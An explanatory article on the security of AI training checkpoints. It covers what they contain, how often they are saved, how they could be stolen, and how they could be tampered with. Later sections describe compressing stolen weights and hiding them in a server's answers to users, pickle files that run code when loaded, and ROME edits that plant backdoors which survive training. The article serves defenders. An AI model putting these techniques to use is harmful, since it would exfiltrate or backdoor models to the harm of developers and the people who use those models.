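# Protecting Training Checkpoints from Theft and Tampering

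## What is a training checkpoint, and why is it also a copy of the model?

A training checkpoint is the state of an AI training run at one step, saved so that the run can resume from there after a failure. Training a large language model takes weeks or months on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. In a cluster of that size, something breaks every few hours. Without checkpoints, the run would have to start over after each breakdown.

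A checkpoint includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code that arranges them into a network can run the model. A checkpoint is therefore a working copy of the model as well as a backup in case hardware fails, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also notes both roles. An attacker can steal the model by copying a checkpoint, or alter the checkpoint and so change every version later trained from it.

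### How a training step works

A language model learns by predicting text. In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compute the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpoint saving, describes the checkpoint for step N as the weights and the optimizer's own numbers at that step, before the update that produces the values for step N+1.

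The optimizer has numbers of its own because most large runs use Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each weight w, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square. Leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and set how far back the averages reach, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight changes steadily when its gradients keep the same sign and hardly changes when they fluctuate between positive and negative. The learning rate η sets the overall size of the change and follows a schedule. For the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, η rose for 8,000 steps to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and then fell along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that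 over 1,200,000 steps. The training program therefore needs the current step number to set η correctly.

### What the files hold

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemizes a checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI's training software. The checkpoint holds the weights, Adam's two averages, counters for steps and text processed, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's configuration. In a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB, everything except the weights and averages fits into 0.04 GiB.

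| Saved item | What goes wrong on resuming without it | Does running the model require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | There is nothing to resume | Yes |
| Optimizer state (Adam's two averages) | The first updates are noisy or far too large | No |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | The learning rate is wrong | No |
| Position in the data | The run repeats or skips text | No |
| Random-number state | The run continues, but along a slightly different path | No |

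Sources differ slightly on how much a training run needs its optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as an essential part of a checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) says that omitting it causes large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. The milder description is probably more accurate, since Adam rebuilds its averages from new gradients, though no one wants to risk an expensive run on that recovery. This matters for security because someone who has only the weights can still train the model further with a fresh optimizer.

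The small items make an exact restart possible. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sometimes roll a run back several steps after changing its code, to check that the loss curve repeats bit for bit (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). That check can succeed only if the data and the random numbers repeat too. Researchers at Meta require that training neither skip a batch nor use one twice. They therefore save every GPU's position in the data at every step, in one small file, although they write the weights to permanent storage only every hundred steps (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

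### Fourteen bytes per weight

GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so the forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights. But a single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. Mixed-precision training gets round this by keeping a second, 32-bit "master" copy of each weight, to which the optimizer applies its changes. With Adam, each weight then accounts for:

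- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each

The total is 14 bytes per weight, so a model with one trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 14 TB. The 16-bit weights take up 2 TB of that and are enough to run the model. *LLMTailor* gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

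Formats vary, and few real checkpoints take exactly 14 bytes per weight. Tao and colleagues save 12, leaving out the 16-bit weights because the software can rebuild them from the master copy on loading. The omission makes no difference to a thief, who can round the master copy to 16 bits and get the same 2 TB model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Each checkpoint was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per weight. Slides on a storage benchmark from OpenSFS (2026), a group concerned with large shared file systems, list 105 GB for a model of 8 billion weights, 912 GB for 70 billion and 5.29 TB for 405 billion, all about 13 bytes per weight, but 18 TB for a nominal trillion. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured 18 GiB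 for a model of about 3 billion weights, or some 6 bytes each, which is what three 16-bit numbers would take.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each word through only a small part of the network, but their checkpoints still hold all the weights. The 1,863 GiB example is from a model with 167 billion weights, of which about 8 billion are active for any one word.

### Shards and background writes

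A model of this size is split across many GPUs, and each machine writes its own part of the checkpoint, producing many files called shards. In the Solar Open run, 48 of the 60 training machines wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. A shard holds a slice of large tables of numbers and is useful only to someone who knows where the slice belongs.

Older systems tied the shards to the layout of the cluster that wrote them. Tao and colleagues' software stores each shard with a description of its place in the complete table, so a run can resume on a cluster with a different layout. The laboratory, or anyone else who has the files, can also use these descriptions to inspect a checkpoint or export it to another format without first running a GPU job to load all of it.

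The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to stop training until everything is in storage, which is called synchronous saving. Asynchronous saving stops training only while the state is copied from the GPUs to the machines' ordinary memory. The machines then write it to storage while the GPUs start the next step. Andersen and colleagues compared the two methods on a single GPU, saving their 3-billion-parameter model every 100 steps. Training kept 89% of its normal speed with asynchronous saves and 70% with synchronous ones. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues spread the copying over idle moments within each step. Saving at every step on up to 16,384 GPUs, they cut the pause in training from between 7 and 13 seconds to 0.04 seconds or less. Asynchronous saving requires each machine to hold an additional copy of the state in memory until the write finishes.

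### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes the work that a failure wipes out. The Young–Daly formula finds the balance. Let δ be the time for which one save stalls training, T the interval between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saves then cost a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M, so lost work costs a fraction T/(2M). The total is

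δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2δM)

If a save takes 30 seconds and failures are three hours (10,800 seconds) apart on average, the best interval between saves is T = √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At that interval, saving and redoing lost work each take about 3.7% of the run's time. The run saves 107 times a day and, at 14 TB per save, writes 1.5 petabytes a day.

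The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any time and that a save is short compared with the time between failures. Lablup found that real losses cluster. Some interruptions came just after a save, because operators had stopped the job deliberately, and others came two or three hours into an interval. Lablup still used the formula as a target. Each save stalled its run for an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, and runs ended abnormally once every 56.2 hours. During the main phase of training, the best interval would have been 45 minutes, but the actual one was 133 minutes. In the last phase, the interval fell to 81 minutes and the total overhead to 1.82% of training time, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%. Missing the optimum adds little overhead, which helps explain why real intervals differ so much from the formula's result.

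Three hours between failures is roughly what Meta saw in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these 47 were planned and 419 were not, so an unexpected one came every 3.1 hours. (The figure of 2.78 hours, which Wan and colleagues and others repeat as Meta's hardware failure rate, comes out only if one counts all 466, planned maintenance included.)

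Salpekar and colleagues, also at Meta, give more recent figures. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, on twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 used. For 100,000 GPUs they give a failure every 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. That rate is surprisingly high, since scaling up the figure from the smaller job would give one failure every 50 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours as the typical time between failures for one GPU, which would mean a failure every 48 to 60 minutes across 100,000 GPUs, counting GPU failures alone. Either servers in the larger cluster fail nearly three times as often, or the two Meta figures count different things.

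| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Best interval for a 30-second save | Saves per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 480 | 56.2 hours | 58 minutes | 25 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 13.6 minutes | 106 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 12.5 minutes | 115 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 339 |

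Clusters of the same size can have different interruption rates. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble about once a week while training on 480 GPUs, the same number Lablup used. Lablup's runs broke off three times as often, though its count includes failures of other kinds. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between failures of core hardware.

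### Memory, local disk and shared storage

At the largest scale, shared storage is too slow for the save schedule that the formula gives. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses a limit of 5% of training time for saves. Under that limit, a cluster of 16,000 chips that saves every 9.3 minutes can spend 28 seconds on each save, and one of 100,000 chips can spend only 4.4 seconds. Writing a 14 TB checkpoint in those times requires speeds of 500 GB and 3,200 GB per second, respectively. The storage system in Lablup's report has a maximum write speed of 250 GB per second and averaged 40 GB per second during saves.

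Developers therefore save checkpoints to several tiers of storage, quickly and often to nearby storage and less often to distant storage. *Multi-tier checkpointing*, part of the documentation for Google's chip-training program MaxText, describes this arrangement. Each machine keeps recent checkpoints in its own memory, other machines in the cluster hold replicas, and cloud storage keeps a backup. After a failure, each machine fetches its shards from the fastest source that still has them. Google Cloud reports that this raised the share of time spent on useful training by 6.59% on a job with 35,000 chips. ByteDance's system uses memory and local solid-state disks. It stores each machine's backup on another machine outside the groups that work most closely with the first, because ByteDance removes whole groups at once when it suspects a fault.

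Asynchronous and tiered saving shorten the best interval between saves under the Young–Daly formula, because δ counts only the time training is paused. With three hours between failures and a stall of 0.04 seconds, the best interval is 29 seconds. That is not much longer than one of the 20-second steps Meta describes, so saving at every step makes sense.

In Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs, the near tiers handle individual failures, and the checkpoint in permanent storage is for restarting the whole system. The cluster writes that full checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which is longer than the 18 minutes between failures. This works because the cluster trains 10 to 20 complete replicas of the model side by side, and a failure takes out only one of them. The replacement machines copy the current state from the memory of a running replica over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol.

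A thief could find the complete model in many places even before anyone reads a checkpoint: in every replica's GPUs, in the memory of the machines around them, perhaps on those machines' local disks, and in shared storage, where saved files tend to stay. Over 55 days, Lablup saved 523 checkpoints to its storage, which grew by about 510 TB, mainly because of them. That is enough space for almost 400 complete copies of the model, each from a slightly different stage of training.

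### Who reads a checkpoint afterwards

The training job itself reads checkpoints most often, because it loads one when it restarts. Restarts are common even when the hardware works. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers had changed the algorithm or the code. In the Solar Open run, loading the checkpoint and training data after a restart took 33 minutes on average, and each machine read about 200 GB into its page cache, the part of memory where the operating system keeps recently used files. Some of those reads came from data that an earlier session had left in the cache, so parts of what a job loads can stay in a machine's memory after the job ends.

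Developers also test the model on benchmarks throughout training, to see whether it is still improving and to choose between versions. These tests need only the weights. They may run inside the training job or on other machines, which then receive a copy of the weights. Evaluation is also one way Meta's engineers notice that a faulty chip has damaged the model. To find the chip, they do small diagnostic training runs on individual servers with fixed data and fixed arithmetic, save a checkpoint from each, and look for the server whose checkpoint differs.

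Further training creates the most copies. Llama 3's pre-training, for example, had three stages: the main one, a second on longer texts, and a short final one in which the learning rate fell to zero. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the final stage to produce the finished pre-trained model. From that model, Meta trained a reward model, which scores answers, and then the assistant, in six rounds of two training stages each. This produced at least a dozen more models, and at each stage Meta again averaged the results of several experiments. All these models descend from the same few pre-training checkpoints, so a change to one of those checkpoints could affect them all.

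To release a model, a developer removes everything from the checkpoint except the weights, often converts them to a more compact format, and copies them to each group of machines that will answer users. If the developer publishes the model, as Meta did with Llama 3, it can no longer count the copies or benefit from keeping the weights secret, but it still needs to ensure that people download the version it meant to publish.

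Only restarting a run, or continuing it directly into a new training stage, requires the full 14 TB. The evaluation team, the fine-tuning team and the serving machines can all work from 2 TB. Those 2 TB are also the part worth stealing, and their smaller size makes them easier to steal.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers protect three properties of a checkpoint. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the checkpoint, so theft violates it. Integrity means that the checkpoint is still exactly what the training run wrote. Availability means that the run can load a good checkpoint when it has to restart. Improving one property can weaken another. For example, a replica in another machine's memory improves availability but gives a thief another place to steal the checkpoint from.

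Integrity can fail without an attacker. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced one fault to 32 neighboring weights, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. An accidental change like this is called corruption, while a deliberate, unauthorized change is called tampering. Someone who tampers with weights can choose a change that is much harder to notice than this one.

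Hashes and digital signatures help detect changes to files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets anyone check that the key's holder approved a particular hash.

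## What would someone gain by stealing a checkpoint?

A thief can use a stolen checkpoint in three ways. The simplest is to run the model as it is. With some example data and more hardware, the thief can also fine-tune it, which means training it briefly to change its behavior. And with a large cluster, the thief can carry on the training run and end up with a better model than the one stolen. For a model with one trillion weights, these uses require:

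| Use | Needed from the checkpoint | Size | What the thief must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Weights | 2 TB, or 0.5 TB compressed to 4 bits | One or two GPU servers |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 2 TB | More GPUs and example data |
| Continuing the training run | Weights, preferably with optimizer state | Up to 14 TB | A training cluster and a large body of text |

Most thieves would have little reason to take the other 12 TB, because they could train the model further with a fresh optimizer, and the saved position in the training data is useless without that data.

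### What else the thief needs

The founding analysis of weight theft, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), lists only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) as prerequisites for abusing stolen weights. It estimates that running a model like GPT-4 costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or less than $7 per million words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

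RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. A thief may also be able to infer it from the weights. Checkpoint files usually label each table of numbers with its name and shape, which shows the number of layers and their width. The shapes do not reveal some settings, such as how the model keeps track of word order, but training software often saves these in the run's configuration.

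The thief also needs the tokenizer, the table that turns text into numbered tokens. It takes up only a few megabytes, and some developers publish theirs. Free serving software can run most common model designs, though an unusual one would take some programming. A server with eight GPUs of 192 GB each has about 1.5 TB of GPU memory. The 16-bit model needs two such servers, and a 4-bit version fits on one. The thief can run the model on rented servers.

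### Early checkpoints and finished ones

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text of all kinds. The model mostly learns to refuse dangerous requests later, from example answers and training that rewards refusals. A checkpoint saved before that stage may have the dangerous knowledge without the refusals. It is awkward to use because it continues a text instead of answering a question, but a thief can largely fix that with a few sample questions and answers in the prompt or a short round of fine-tuning. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training text, the stolen checkpoint will lack much of that knowledge.

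Someone who steals a finished model can also misuse it with little difficulty. Fine-tuning can remove its refusals, and the filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

An early checkpoint's value depends on who has it. The loss falls steeply at the start of training and slowly afterwards, so a half-trained model is much closer to the finished one than to an untrained one. It still performs worse than it could after that much training, because a high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating until the rate falls near the end. Someone who can only run models would rather have the finished assistant. A rival developer might prefer the last pre-training checkpoint, which it can turn into its own product. Even a half-trained checkpoint would save that rival about half the computation needed for pre-training.

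### How long the copying takes

Sending S bytes over a connection of B bits per second takes 8S/B seconds. For 2 TB at 1 gigabit per second, that is 8 × 2 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours | 130 days |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
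| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 2-bit weights | 0.25 TB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1-bit weights | 0.125 TB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A thief might keep to the slower speed, which is 1% of the faster one, to avoid attention. Copying is much quicker inside a data center. At the 40 GB per second that Lablup's storage averaged during saves, 2 TB takes 50 seconds. One more read could also go unnoticed in the traffic of a cluster that writes 14 TB at every save. Getting the data out of the building is the slow step, unless the thief can carry out a disk.

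### How far the weights can shrink

Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a few values (16 at 4 bits), so that it takes fewer bits to store. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 evaluations of quantized models. They took the original model's score above what guessing would earn and measured how much of it each quantized version kept. For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, the 4-bit versions kept 96% to 99%. The 3-bit versions ranged from 64% with plain rounding to 94.5% with the best of four methods. At 2 bits, the version made with GPTQ, a widely used method, kept only 8%.

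Four-bit versions also did well in a more practical test. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) covers eleven models making medical decisions. At a target risk of 5%, the 4-bit version could replace the original in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Two models with 72 billion weights reached 100%.

Larger models seem to tolerate compression better. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment with 3-bit GPTQ in which average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 59.2% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but only from 79.0% to 77.0% for one with 70 billion. Newer methods also make 2-bit compression more workable than the GPTQ result suggests. In *Unfolding the Leech Lattice* (2026), 2-bit versions of Qwen3 models lost 14.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at 4 billion weights, 10.6 at 8 billion and 6.9 at 14 billion. If the trend continues, a frontier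 model might lose very little at 2 bits, but that means extrapolating from 14 billion weights to a trillion.

All these methods produce a model that can run quickly in its compressed form. A thief does not need that, since the stolen file only has to be small in transit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, then rebuilt the full-size model and fine-tuned it to repair the damage. Qwen2-1.5B, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and fine-tuned on a billion tokens, scored 54.9% on MMLU, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights with the same fine-tuning scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

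Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits down to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their larger test went less well, with Qwen2-7B falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, but they used only 50 million tokens to repair it, a twentieth as many. They suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, based on Llama-3-70B, but there they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not what the model could still do. It is therefore safe to assume that a thief can compress a model to 4 bits. Two bits is plausible for a large model, and anything near 1 bit is unproven at frontier scale.

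Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had broken into a server that answers users and had to hide the weights inside its answers. The time in days is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights (2.88 × 10¹³ bits), 200,000 accounts and s = 0.1. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day (12.24 million bits), the thief needs 118 days to extract the uncompressed weights, or 3.7 days if they are compressed 32-fold.

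The 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model had already dropped to 48.4% at 0.58 bits. With milder compression, to 1.15 bits, the theft would still take only about 8.5 days. How much compression improves the thief's chances depends on the server's traffic. With an assumed 0.1% chance of detection per day, an uncompressed theft lasting 118 days already succeeds 89% of the time, so compression adds little. If the server sends only text, the uncompressed theft takes 6,000 days and almost always fails, while 32-fold compression cuts it to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%.

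### Who steals weights, and by what route

RAND based its analysis on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 national security specialists. It sorts attackers into five levels of capability, from OC1 to OC5. OC3 includes skilled hackers and disgruntled employees, and OC5 covers the best-funded operations by states. It lists 38 ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the two higher ones.

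Several of the listed routes apply especially well to checkpoints. Attackers can look for extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a training run produces hundreds of copies. They can also exploit exposed credentials, badly configured storage, and outside vendors with access. RAND argues that developers can protect weights by making people use them through interfaces that prevent copying, since most work does not require reading the whole file. Restarting a training run is an exception, because the job must load every weight.

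The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders, but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and espionage through people. Their feasibility scores assume a victim with the basic security of an average technology company, so they overstate the danger to a well-defended laboratory. But RAND thinks its overall assessment may understate the danger, because national security experts told it that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

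The best-known leaks were simpler. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a predecessor of Llama 3, to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral leak became public in January 2024, and the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of the model. The LLaMA leak probably also began with a copy that had been shared legitimately.

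In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). On November 9, Fireworks wrote in an update that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

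"Incomplete" could mean that the intruders got only some of the shards, or that the models themselves were unfinished. Since Fireworks mainly serves open models, the weights were probably customized versions of models that anyone can download, and the customization would be the part worth stealing. The intruders may not have been after weights. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the attack to a wider trade in stolen access to language models. On October 24, attackers also reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that had been breached the day before.

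Fireworks took nearly five weeks to go from having no evidence of access to models to confirming that access had occurred. That delay is worrying for a laboratory that keeps checkpoints with outside companies.

### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. If a rival can acquire most of a model's ability by asking it questions, breaking in to copy the weights may not be worth the trouble. Much of the evidence for this comes from a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese AI companies by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and write that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

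The amount of data is small. A billion tokens of English text is about 4.5 GB, so ten billion would take up about a fortieth of the space of a trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight. But collecting the data leaves traces. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The American companies' complaints support the advisory's general account, but it is harder to establish how much of each Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

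Distilled models also tend to fall short of the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They could still sell similar models for less. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries usually perform significantly worse than their source.

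A distiller must be able to query a model, which rules out unreleased models, but a thief could steal their checkpoints from early in training. A distiller also needs a capable model to train and the hardware to train it, while a thief needs only a server or two. Developers can block a distiller's accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. They have no such control over a stolen copy. Stolen weights also improve distillation, since the thief can query the model without limit and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

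Distillation probably makes theft less attractive to companies that want a cheap product not far behind the leaders. But it is a poor substitute for theft when someone wants the leading model itself, or one still in training.

### When the weights are already public

Once a developer has published a model, securing individual copies of it has no value, as RAND notes. Before the release, theft could give a rival a head start or take away the developer's chance to withhold the model if safety tests go badly. Unpublished files, such as the optimizer state and earlier checkpoints, keep some value after the release, mainly for people who want to continue the training.

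Tampering still matters after release, because an attacker who alters the published files could affect the many people who download them and build products on them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, reported an intrusion but no evidence of tampering with public models. Copying those models would hardly have mattered, since anyone can download them.

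## How can a checkpoint be tampered with?

An attacker tampers with a checkpoint by changing what the training job will load at its next restart. This usually requires permission to write to storage, whereas theft requires only reading the checkpoint. The attacker can alter a stored file, replace it with another, delete it, or change the model in a machine's memory before a save. In the table, "inferred" marks attacks that follow from how checkpoints work but are not based on a published experiment.

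| What changes | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Does further training preserve it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden in a file | Write access to one file that the job loads unsafely | The attacker's commands run on the training machines | Not the code itself, but possibly what it changed | Demonstrated |
| Weights, damaged at random | Write access to any shard with weights | A worse model or a failed run | Training repairs mild damage | Known from accidents |
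| Weights, edited for a purpose | Write access to the right shards, and a copy of the model to prepare the edit | A backdoor, or false answers on one subject | Often, at least in part | Demonstrated on small models |
| The whole model | Write access to every shard, or to the record of which checkpoint is current | Training continues from the attacker's model | Yes | Inferred |
| Optimizer state | Write access to the shards that hold it | Updates of the wrong size or direction | The false values fade, but their effect on the weights can stay | Inferred |
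| Data position | Write access to one small file | Repeated or skipped text | Yes, though the effect is probably small | Inferred |
| The current checkpoint, swapped for an older one (rollback) | Permission to overwrite it, or to change the record of which is current | Lost work, or the return of an old fault | The run redoes the work, but a lost repair stays lost | Inferred |
| Deleted files | Permission to delete | Lost work | Does not apply | Needs no special technique |

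### Code hidden in the file

Python, the language of most AI training software, has a built-in method, called pickle, for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one type of instruction tells Python to call a named function with given arguments. Complex objects need this because Python can only rebuild them by running code. But whoever writes the file picks the function, and it can be one that runs commands on the machine when someone loads the file.

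Weights are plain tables of numbers, so they can be saved without pickle. The rest of a checkpoint contains more varied data, which pickle can save all at once. Many checkpoints contain pickle data because PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has a file format built on pickle.

An attacker can tamper with a checkpoint by adding a command that runs when the file is loaded. This was possible in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for building recommendation systems, because of a software flaw publicly listed as CVE-2025-23298. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, explains that the library's function for restoring training state from a checkpoint called PyTorch's loader without any safety setting. He made a checkpoint containing a command, and when the function loaded the file, the command ran before any weights had loaded. Checking the weights after loading would therefore have been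 too late to stop the command.

A command embedded in a checkpoint file runs with the same privileges as the program that loads the file. A training job can read the whole model and communicate with the rest of the cluster, and after a failure it often restarts without anyone looking at the files. An attacker who can write to one checkpoint file could therefore read all the weights, so tampering can also lead to theft.

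The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 22, 2025, and the public advisory followed on August 13. NVIDIA's fix restricts the loader to a list of approved object types. PyTorch made a similar change, so its recent versions accept only tables of numbers and a few simple types unless the programmer turns the restriction off. Girnus describes a demonstration rather than a real attack, and few language-model developers would use this library. But the same kind of mistake keeps appearing in other software. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes one in a tool for converting checkpoints, and Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes another in a popular library of image models.

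Code hidden in a checkpoint can change the model before the next save. The code itself does not normally carry over, because the job saves the model's current state and not the file it loaded. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack it called Sleepy Pickle, in which code inside a model file alters the weights as they load. Inspecting only the weights in the file would not reveal the attack. If a training job loaded such a file, its next checkpoint would contain the altered weights but not the code.

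### What safetensors prevents

A format that holds only numbers removes this danger. The best known is safetensors, from Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a list of its tables, giving each one's name, shape, number type and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to specify a function call, so the loader just copies numbers into memory. Opening the file cannot run an attacker's code unless the loader has a bug.

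The safetensors format does not protect against tampering with the weights. An attacker with write access can change a weight without touching the file's header, or replace the whole file with an older one, and the result is still a valid safetensors file. Software that saves the weights as safetensors may also keep the optimizer state or settings in a pickle file, and a single unsafe file is enough for an attack.

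Converting old checkpoints to the safer format is also risky because the converter has to read the pickle file first. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model and used it to impersonate the automated account that converts models to safetensors on Hugging Face's site. An attacker could have used that account to propose changes to other people's models and replace them. The flaw was in the conversion service, and the finished safetensors files would have looked normal.

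### Editing the weights

An attacker who overwrites weights at random will damage the model and raise its loss. Training can repair mild damage, because each gradient update adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the damage is severe, the run fails and the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. This wastes computing time and perhaps weeks of engineers' work, especially if the damage looks like a hardware fault.

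A targeted edit changes the model's behavior in one respect and leaves the rest unchanged. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) gives an example with GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company used a modified version of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a research method for changing a single fact in a model, to make GPT-2-XL give harmful medical advice.

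ROME works on one of the matrices by which the model multiplies its internal signals. If the matrix is W and the incoming signal is a vector k, the layer computes Wk. ROME adds to W a matrix made from two vectors, u and v, which changes the result to

(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + u(v · k)

The number v · k is large when the text concerns the chosen subject and close to zero for most other text. The model therefore gives new answers on that subject and behaves almost as before on everything else. The edit changes one matrix in one layer, so it could be contained entirely in a few shards of a checkpoint.

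Further training is unlikely to undo an edit that does not affect the loss. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the training text, the gradient contains no signal against the backdoor. The edit can then weaken only through random drift in the weights and through weight decay, a small pull towards zero that AdamW applies at every step. With a typical decay setting of 0.1 and Llama 3's peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, decay removes 0.0008% of an edit per step. At that rate, halving the edit would take about 87,000 steps, and it would take longer at lower learning rates. Training on related behavior can weaken a backdoor much faster.

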